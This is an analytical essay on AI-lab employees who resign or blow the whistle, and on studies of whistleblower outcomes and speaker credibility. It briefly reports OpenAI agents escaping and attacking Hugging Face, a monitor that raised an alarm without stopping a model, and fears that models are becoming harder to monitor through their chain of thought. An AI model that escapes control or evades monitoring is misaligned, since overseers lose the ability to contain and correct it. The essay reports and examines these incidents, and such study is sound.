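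Sam Altman replied that he agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. He didn't say whether it had kept its promise. Later that month, the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, reported that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

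Even if those sources were right, whether OpenAI was behind on its promise depends on the wording. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units over four years, or about four in the first ten months at an even pace. The team could have been short of chips while the company was on schedule, especially if OpenAI planned to provide most of the power later. If staff had understood the promise as a fifth of everything the company was using at the time, four units would have seemed far too few. Allocation records would show what the team received, but not whether OpenAI would have kept the promise over the full four years, because it dissolved the team in May 2024.

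Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. That is a reason to want those records, but not to think he was lying. He had led the team and knew what it had asked for.

Other safety staff were leaving too, and by August around half of them had gone within months, according to Fortune. Outsiders can roughly count departures from public profiles, but usually can't tell from them why people left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit terms that April, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for everyone who left, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for the systems it was close to building. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over publication. OpenAI did not comment. Comparing the drafts researchers submitted with the versions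 OpenAI let them publish would be a good test of his claims about publishing.

### Kokotajlo's and Saunders's more specific claims

In June 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI as capable as people. He also claimed, much more narrowly, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from the joint safety board it had with OpenAI, which was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after the newspaper published the story.

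Kokotajlo's claim named a product, a country and a missing approval, so Microsoft's staff could check it. A charge of recklessness alone would not have forced Microsoft to make a similar correction. The episode is mostly evidence about Microsoft's conduct, but it also suggests that OpenAI had limited control over what its largest partner did with its models.

William Saunders, who worked on Leike's team, left OpenAI in February 2024 and told a Senate subcommittee that September about the company's security. He said that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His earlier comparison of OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic got far more press attention, but his testimony was more useful because lists of permissions and records of when engineers fixed the weaknesses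 could confirm or refute it. OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish such records, but could show them to the committee in private.

*The New York Times* had reported two months earlier that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and that the company didn't tell the public. The breach supports the general complaint about weak security, but it isn't direct evidence for Saunders's claim, because the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI kept its models.

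### The four principles of the Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Saunders both signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by taking away vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
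3. It will support open criticism and let these people raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed out that staff already had an anonymous hotline. The hotline partly met the second principle, though a company-run hotline does not reach a regulator.

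The fourth principle was the most controversial, because it might let employees publish trade secrets. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that it would damage trust inside the laboratories. Product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might later disclose what they heard. This is a serious objection, and the damage could begin before anyone disclosed anything.

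The signatories tried to limit the danger by requiring people to use other processes first. But the principle doesn't settle who decides that a process has failed. If Paul reports the skipped test through the hotline and hears nothing for a month, he may conclude that the company is ignoring him, while the company may still be interviewing his colleagues. A deadline would help, such as the three months that the European directive on whistleblowers usually gives the authorities to respond.

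The independent organisation in the second principle would reduce the problem further. It could examine Paul's test logs in private, as the nuclear regulator did with General Electric's internal study, and then tell the public whether his charge was true. This would work only if the company let outside experts see confidential material and made clear what its staff could discuss with them. OpenAI and its researchers quarrelled over these conditions in 2026.

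### Zoë Hitzig on advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She was an economist who had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models. She explained her resignation in an essay in *The New York Times*.

OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and not to sell people's conversations to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but she feared that once OpenAI depended on the income, it would have strong reasons to weaken them.

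Most of her evidence was public. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, which gives advertisers unusual power to manipulate them. She also pointed to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned both promises. She added from her own experience that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Readers can't check that impression, but they can assess the rest of her argument without it.

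OpenAI could reply that advertisements pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription, and that subscribers give it an income Facebook lacked. The comparison with Facebook is therefore imperfect. But anyone can test Hitzig's forecast by saving OpenAI's advertising rules each year and comparing them. She also suggested alternatives that a legislator could judge on their merits without knowing who she is, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent board binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations.

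### David Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. On 3 October 2026 he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

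OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", meaning that it releases systems, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson called this trial and error. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. If each launch has a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, a company that makes twelve has roughly a one in five chance of at least one serious failure. That risk may be acceptable for an offensive chatbot, but not for an attack on a hospital's computers.

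He pointed to recent failures, including the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face that summer. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather excited Chinese retelling of the essay, he also described a later incident in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI could check that figure against its logs.

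According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection between one person's mistake and a disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. This observation is specific but limited, because OpenAI employs thousands of people and he can't have known them all. The company could answer it by saying how many such people it has hired.

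The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. General Electric's engineers resigned in 1976 because they thought the industry careless. Plant operators know what a meltdown is, but AI researchers disagree about what their worst accident would look like. Aviation became safe partly through trial and error, because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. The best argument for iterative deployment is that small failures teach a company how to avoid large ones. Robinson's answer depends on whether the next failure will be small enough to recover from. He cited Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and had written that AI's rapid acceleration carried a real risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

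OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Some readers were more interested in Robinson's money. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports a demand that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That is reasonable to ask of Robinson, but his answer wouldn't affect whether someone took two and a half hours to stop a model.

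### The three dismissals of October 2026

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and his resignation.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. The next day OpenAI repeated that they had broken clear policies and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers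 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni and that their jobs involved working with people outside the company. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that are too hard to monitor. Nearly everything else is an allegation or a denial.

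| | What OpenAI reportedly objected to | The researcher's answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written | His messages, and the policies in force when he sent them |
| Wang | Her access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Requests to the IT department and email logs |
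| Balesni | No specific objection is public | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and checked with his managers | The original and shared versions, and his managers' replies |

The objections to Korbak and Wang are known from their own accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said the company gave him its reason verbally but never in writing. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

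Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. Constantin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, along with the researchers' reply that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

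Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because plenty of people who work on computer security use them routinely. Suppose 90% of researchers who leak secrets use them with outside contacts, and so do half of those who don't leak. If you thought there was a 10% chance that a researcher was leaking, finding such messages should raise your estimate to only about 17%. OpenAI might reasonably forbid them for work because they leave nothing to inspect, but breaking that rule would be a different offence from revealing a secret. Disappearing messages also hurt the accused researchers, who may have deleted the ones that would have cleared them.

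One suspicion was that Korbak and colleagues were the source for an article in *The Information* on 1 September about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. Researchers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and the article described concerns that the new technique would make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source and that the article had undermined their own work on limiting such designs. The episode shows why the trade-secret objection to the Right to Warn letter is hard to dismiss, since the same fact about how a model works can be both valuable to a competitor and alarming to a safety researcher.

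Their technical warning was less controversial than their dismissal. They wrote that leading models were becoming harder to monitor, and could quote OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had said publicly that the ability to monitor chains of thought was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

OpenAI may have good reasons for not giving details. It has to consider the researchers' privacy and a possible lawsuit, and it can't publish a secret to prove that someone revealed it. But it could say what kind of information was involved, as Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, asked it to do. According to 凤凰网, he thinks safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information matters a great deal in judging whether such a drastic step was justified. Sharing a training method with a rival would be very different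 from telling METR something it needed for the investigation.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent outside researchers a memo after removing the confidential parts. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, the company pointed only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner believed he was really fired for complaining to the board about security, which OpenAI denied.

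Balesni made a similar accusation in 2026, when he wrote on X that he and his colleagues lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Motive is difficult to prove even with every message available, because a company can have two reasons for a dismissal and state only one. The best test would be how OpenAI treats other people who break the same rules. If a sales manager who used disappearing messages with a customer got only a warning, Balesni's explanation would become much more likely.

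Twenty Democratic members of the House asked some of the right questions on 29 October: what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. But they also called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which fits neither side's account very well. OpenAI says the three broke its information rules, and the three say they were doing their jobs and disclosed nothing secret. Outside experts can't give useful advice about a danger unless someone tells them something about it, and the three say they had to do this while the company was still writing the rules. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups.

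### Broken cultures and dated events

Robinson wrote that OpenAI's culture was "broken". Five days later, Korbak and colleagues praised the open culture in which they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until their dismissal. Both descriptions may well be accurate. A company can let its researchers argue freely and still release the model on schedule. Its teams also differ, and someone who oversees safety reports at every launch sees more of the rush to release than someone who spends the summer working with outside auditors.

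OpenAI can't produce a record showing that its culture is sound, so it tends to answer general charges about that culture with an equally general statement that it takes safety seriously. A critic can get a better answer by asking about specific events, such as how many of Robinson's twelve launches OpenAI delayed because of a test result, or how often it refused Leike's team the chips they asked for. Even these numbers need interpreting, since a company that never delays a launch may be reckless or may finish its tests on time.

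Documents also settle less than people expect. Gebru and Google had the same emails but disagreed about whether she had resigned. A document can usually establish what somebody wrote and when, but finding the reason for a decision often requires comparing it with similar decisions.

The members of Congress wrote in their letter that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The members took this account from *The New York Times*, and OpenAI's messages from those months could confirm it. On the day they sent the letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring,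 though OpenAI built the new monitors after it knew what to look for.

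## What case collections and surveys show about people who speak out

Suppose Ruth wants to know, before publishing anything, what usually happens to people who speak out. The cases of Wigand and Kokotajlo are poor guides because they became famous partly for being unusual. Several researchers have tried to answer her question by collecting and counting cases.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) aims to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and news reports, usually for between 90 minutes and three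 hours, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. For example, between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered retaliation.

At least 27 of the 30 people in the sample worked for the organisation they exposed, mostly as mid-level employees or executives, and their average age was 45. At least 77% first reported while still employed there, so the sample contains few people who spoke only after leaving.

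Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied a narrower group, people who had sued drug companies under the federal False Claims Act. Under the Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the American government and normally keeps 15 to 25% of what the government recovers. With help from the Justice Department, the researchers found 17 such cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and 2009. They identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they reported.

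Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) complained that this "study" merely summarised conversations with 26 people. The interviews do give only one side, so they are poor evidence of whether a company secretly told others not to hire someone, though good evidence of whether someone had to sell a house.

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's 1975 book *Resignation in Protest* is about American and British officials who resigned during the twentieth century. It is especially useful because they also counted people who left quietly. They classed a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government loudly, clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. Rotblat, who waited 40 years, would have counted as quiet. According to Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, 8.7% of the Americans who resigned did so in protest, compared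 with 53.8% of the British.

Over 90% of the American officials who resigned left quietly, but many of them were presumably just tired of Washington, so this figure is not the share of objectors who kept silent. If only a quarter of those who resigned objected to a policy, about 35% of the objectors protested. The count excludes officials who objected and stayed.

### Whether people try internal channels first

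Eighteen of the 22 drug company insiders first talked to their superiors, filed an internal complaint, or both. Managers dismissed the complaints of 12 insiders, demanding that they do as they were told, and assured four others that the conduct was legal. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a similar figure from the SEC, which found that about three quarters of the whistleblowers it rewarded had tried internal channels first.

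Beri and Baker's figure is much lower, with only 15 of their 30 whistleblowers reporting inside first. At least 25 eventually went outside. Part of the gap may come from their sources, because a newspaper story can easily leave out an early conversation with a manager that an interviewer would hear about. Their sample also includes two people who never worked for the organisation, and six cases from the intelligence industry, whose staff may have had less faith that complaining to a superior would work.

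A more serious difficulty is that successful internal reports rarely become public cases. Suppose 100 employees act on a concern, and 80 of them go to their managers first. The managers fix the problem for 40 of the 80, another 20 give up, and the last 20 go outside. The other 20 employees go outside immediately, so a list of public cases would show an even split, as Beri and Baker's does. Their figure is therefore compatible with most people reporting internally first.

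The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has collected more recent cases. AIWI reviewed more than 70 and published 22, six about named people and 16 about insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named people, including Kokotajlo and Gebru, tried internal channels first. In the anonymous cases, AIWI judged that internal channels for that kind of concern did not exist, were inadequate, or were part of the problem. It did not ask the companies whether they agreed.

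AIWI found the 16 anonymous cases within about a year, whereas only four of Beri and Baker's 30 people sought anonymity. AI staff may be more cautious than earlier whistleblowers, but the samples would differ anyway because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become notable. Two of those four people later lost their anonymity, and one of AIWI's cases concerns a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team reportedly used to work out which employees had seen leaked information.

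### What they lose

Of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers, at least eight suffered harassment, at least six lost their jobs unfairly, and four received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 13 to 17 of them, made little difference to 7 to 12, and helped 5 to 9. Erin Brockovich, who exposed a Californian utility's pollution, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner, but she had never worked for the utility.

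The 22 drug company insiders did worse. Eighteen said the company had pressured them, five lost their jobs, and five believed the company had stopped others from hiring them. At least eight described the financial consequences as devastating. Only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after their cases ended. None of the four outsiders reported similar problems, which suggests that most of the harm came from the employer, though four is a very small sample. Half of the 26 people developed health problems that they blamed on stress.

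After tax and legal fees, their rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most still thought this was little for the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

These losses are probably greater than those of a typical employee who complains about a drug company. Only six of the 26 set out to sue on the government's behalf. Others learned they could after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work. An employee whose manager listened politely had much less reason to see a lawyer, and so was less likely to end up in the study. But everyone in the study received a share of a settlement, and a whistleblower who suffers the same retaliation and loses the case is far worse off.

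Weisband and Franck could compare people who protested with people who left the same kind of job in silence.

| Later career | Protested publicly | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| US: returned to government in any post | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| US: returned to an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| Britain: returned to an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) cites the book in advising anyone who wants another senior job in Washington not to resign in protest. Shapiro was more sceptical, and asked whether protesters failed to return because they had protested, because another party had taken power, or because they no longer wanted a government job. The American sample may also be small, since the percentages would fit a group of only 34 protesters, of whom four returned to government and one to an equal post.

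The British figures are still hard to explain if protesters are simply difficult people nobody wants to employ. Weisband and Franck attributed the figures to British ministers keeping their seats in Parliament when they resign, which gives them a platform and a career that do not depend on the prime minister.

AI researchers have had something similar, because rival laboratories and safety organisations have been willing to hire critics. Seven people signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter under their own names. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that Neel Nanda still runs a team at Google DeepMind, where he worked when he signed, and that William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. So at least three of the seven work for leading AI companies, a far better record than the drug company insiders had.

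This should reassure Ruth more than Paul. The letter was mostly about the whole industry, its signatories had scarce skills, and six more people signed it anonymously. Lukasz Krupski, another of AIWI's named cases, raised specific safety concerns at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but is still unemployed.

### What AI staff say in interviews and surveys

Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's collection, at least 13 feared retaliation and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, but they all spoke out. A collection of cases leaves out people who stayed silent because of the same fears, so the only way to learn about them is to ask employees who have not spoken out.

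*Call on AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Something like this happened to one of the drug company insiders, who complained and was then given a sales territory where the doctors were more difficult and farther away. The interviews show that some AI company staff fear retaliation, but not how common that fear is.

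*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey that Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, published in October 2026. Of the AI workers who answered, 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

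The question behind the 82% covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the figure can't be read as the share of AI researchers who are hiding a danger. It would include someone who let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass in a product demonstration. An employee who says nothing in a meeting may also write to the manager later. "AI workers" could mean people training models at OpenAI or people adding a chatbot to a shop's website. Nobody should apply the figure to the leading laboratories without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them.

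Recent events may also have made the answers gloomier. Mousicos reported the survey less than a month after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

A survey by AIWI and Coventry University fits Ruth's question much better. It is open only to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what they know about reporting channels and what stops them from speaking. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. To exclude impostors, the survey includes simple questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and plans to publish a report.

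Even if every respondent is genuine, the employees who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees distrust its reporting channels. If 10% of them fill in the survey but only 2% of the other 800 do, 20 of the 36 responses, or 56%, will express distrust, although the true figure is 20%. The survey could also understate distrust, because the most frightened employees may not risk answering. AIWI promises that it collects no metadata, but its explanation of how it detects impostors mentions monitoring "metadata on survey completion". This may only mean how long people take to answer, but a nervous employee who reads it could reasonably decide not to respond.

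People can also give reassuring answers on a questionnaire while having serious worries. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) examined 44 sessions at a consulting firm in which employees rated several aspects of their work and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and later voiced a substantial concern. A laboratory that asks its staff to rate their trust in management from one to five could miss many of their worries.

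A university could improve on this evidence by surveying a random sample of each laboratory's staff, but it would need the companies' help. At least one company has opposed a far more modest effort, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. It sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

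The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, sends its survey to the companies. Only five of nine completed it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies can describe their policies but are badly placed to say whether their employees trust them.

### Whether disclosure leads to change

AIWI found some change at the company in each of its six named cases. For example, Google ended its plan for a censored Chinese search engine after Jack Poulson resigned over it, and Microsoft altered the safety features of an image generator that Shane Jones had criticised. But six cases picked from more than 70 can't show how often speaking out works, and the companies may have had other reasons for the changes.

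Kokotajlo's case is unusually good evidence that speaking out had an effect. Kelsey Piper has said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours of her article about its exit agreement. The next day Sam Altman announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The change came quickly and matched the complaint exactly, so coincidence is very unlikely. The effect on legislation is much less certain. AIWI wrote that his case had influenced California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill, but acknowledged on the same page that the direct link is unknown.

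The other collections are even less useful for estimating a success rate. Kesselheim and colleagues chose only cases that ended in a settlement. The drug companies paid about $6.3 billion in those 17 cases, but the payments don't show that the companies behaved better afterwards. One whistleblower thought they wouldn't, and advised others not to bother. Beri and Baker likewise say that their sample contains only successful reports. At least 53% of the organisations in it later faced another whistleblowing case. Most were huge, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so the later cases may have been unrelated to the earlier ones. Still, Paul shouldn't assume that exposing one skipped test would make his laboratory careful about everything else.

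These collections also leave out what people achieve by staying. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned instead. Shapiro credited them with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes and with prompting the impeachment investigation. He also defended Robert Bork, the next in line, who disagreed with the order but carried it out. Bork stayed, kept the prosecutor's office running and appointed Cox's successor. A list of successful protest resignations would include Richardson and Ruckelshaus but leave out Bork's part in the result.

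### Fraud cases and forecasts of danger

All the drug company cases were about fraud. Beri and Baker's sample is more varied, with seven cases of fraud and six of safety violations, but at least 27 of the 30 people knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing when they reported it. Paul is in a similar position because he knows which test the laboratory skipped and when. The figures on retaliation are therefore a rough guide for him, though most people in the sample reported before they left.

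Ruth can't have that kind of knowledge about whether AI will escape human control. She is more like an official who leaves over a lawful policy, as Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over its economic policy. Acheson left quietly because he thought the president had the right to decide and should answer for the decision to Congress and the voters. AI companies don't have that kind of authority from an election, so Ruth has less reason to defer to her company.

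It is also harder to tell whether a warning like Ruth's has succeeded. A fraud case can end with a settlement on a known date, but if her warning leads companies to take more care and no catastrophe follows, it will look much like a false alarm. A useful collection of field warnings would have to record what each person predicted, by when, and what companies did in response. It should also include people who gave the same warning without resigning, such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic. Someone could start one with the statements of autumn 2026, before anybody knows which will become famous.

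## Whether audiences do and should believe people who leave

Readers of Ruth's essay have to decide now how seriously to take it, years before anyone could check a collection of past forecasts to see whether people like her are usually right.

When someone leaves an AI company to warn the public, readers can ask whether she is sincere, whether she knows something relevant that other people don't, and whether her claim is true. The answers can differ. One former employee may sincerely believe that AI will escape human control, although her job taught her nothing about it. Another may know more than almost anybody and still be wrong. A third might hate his old manager and hope for a book contract, and still be right that nobody ran the biological weapons test in March.

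When someone leaves a company to warn about AI, the public mostly argues about whether they are sincere. This may be because most people feel able to judge motives, but few can judge a claim about how well a laboratory monitors its models.

### What makes a speaker persuasive

In 1966 the psychologists Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave people arguments about law enforcement, telling some that the speaker was a criminal and others that he was a prosecutor. The criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, which was against his own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to illustrate that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

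A researcher who warns about the technology that made her rich should gain credibility by speaking against her own interest, as the criminal did when he argued for stronger law enforcement. But his audience learned only that he probably wasn't lying to help himself. He may have known no more than they did about whether stronger enforcement reduces crime.

In 1978, Eagly, Wood and Chaiken distinguished between suspecting a speaker of knowledge bias, where his background distorts what he knows, and suspecting him of reporting bias, where his audience distorts what he is willing to say. Their participants read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. They found it more convincing if he had a business background than if he was an environmentalist, and more convincing if he was addressing the company's supporters than if he was addressing environmentalists.

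People who distrust AI warnings usually suspect reporting bias, in which the speaker distorts the truth for money or attention. Knowledge bias, in which the speaker's own information is skewed, may be more common. A researcher who joined a laboratory because she already feared AI has probably spent years among people who share that fear, and she may remember the alarming tests better than the dull ones.

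These experiments suggest that Jacob Coxon's warning was more persuasive because it was surprising from someone who had worked on making models more capable, not on safety. But a safety researcher probably knows more about whether the safeguards work.

How much the speaker matters also depends on the reader. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people a message containing two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Six arguments persuaded people more than two if they expected to discuss the topic later, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Likability did influence people who expected to discuss a different topic. A congressional aide who has to brief a committee on Ruth's essay may therefore focus mainly on her arguments, while someone who sees it on a phone between other posts may react mainly to Ruth herself.

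Distrust can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people initially discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but accepted more of it later, as they stopped connecting the content with its source. Readers may similarly dismiss an unsupported accusation against a laboratory when it comes from a former employee who has joined a rival, then vaguely remember it as fact a few months later.

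### Whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps

People who suspect a speaker's motives often ask the speaker to disclose any conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the person receiving advice. Some students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimate was too high, and only some of the estimators paired with these advisers learned about the conflict.

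*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, reports the experiment, which had 147 participants and used jars that held $18.16 on average.

| | Advisers earned more for accuracy | Advisers earned more for high estimates, undisclosed | Advisers earned more for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
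| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, and their errors grew by about 30%.

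Errors were larger with disclosure because individual estimates varied more. The average estimate was still almost exactly right, because students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed their estimates up. The fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but that advice was also about $19,000 higher than when the conflict was hidden.

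Other experiments have had different results. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) cite three studies in which disclosure improved the advice. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona, found that disclosure may hurt laypeople in most cases where an adviser has a conflict but gives unbiased advice, presumably because they discount good advice. Disclosure helped when laypeople could also consult unbiased advisers.

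Ruth isn't in quite the same position as the coin advisers, who could earn more by misleading people. She should still disclose her interests, if only because readers would rightly distrust her if they found out later. But disclosing them may make her feel entitled to be a little less careful. She could finish her essay before writing the disclosure, and ask somebody who disagrees with her to check it.

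Readers may also find it hard to ignore a number even when they distrust its source. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the American population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted towards the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a former employee writes that there is a 50% chance of extinction, sceptical readers may raise their own estimates without meaning to.

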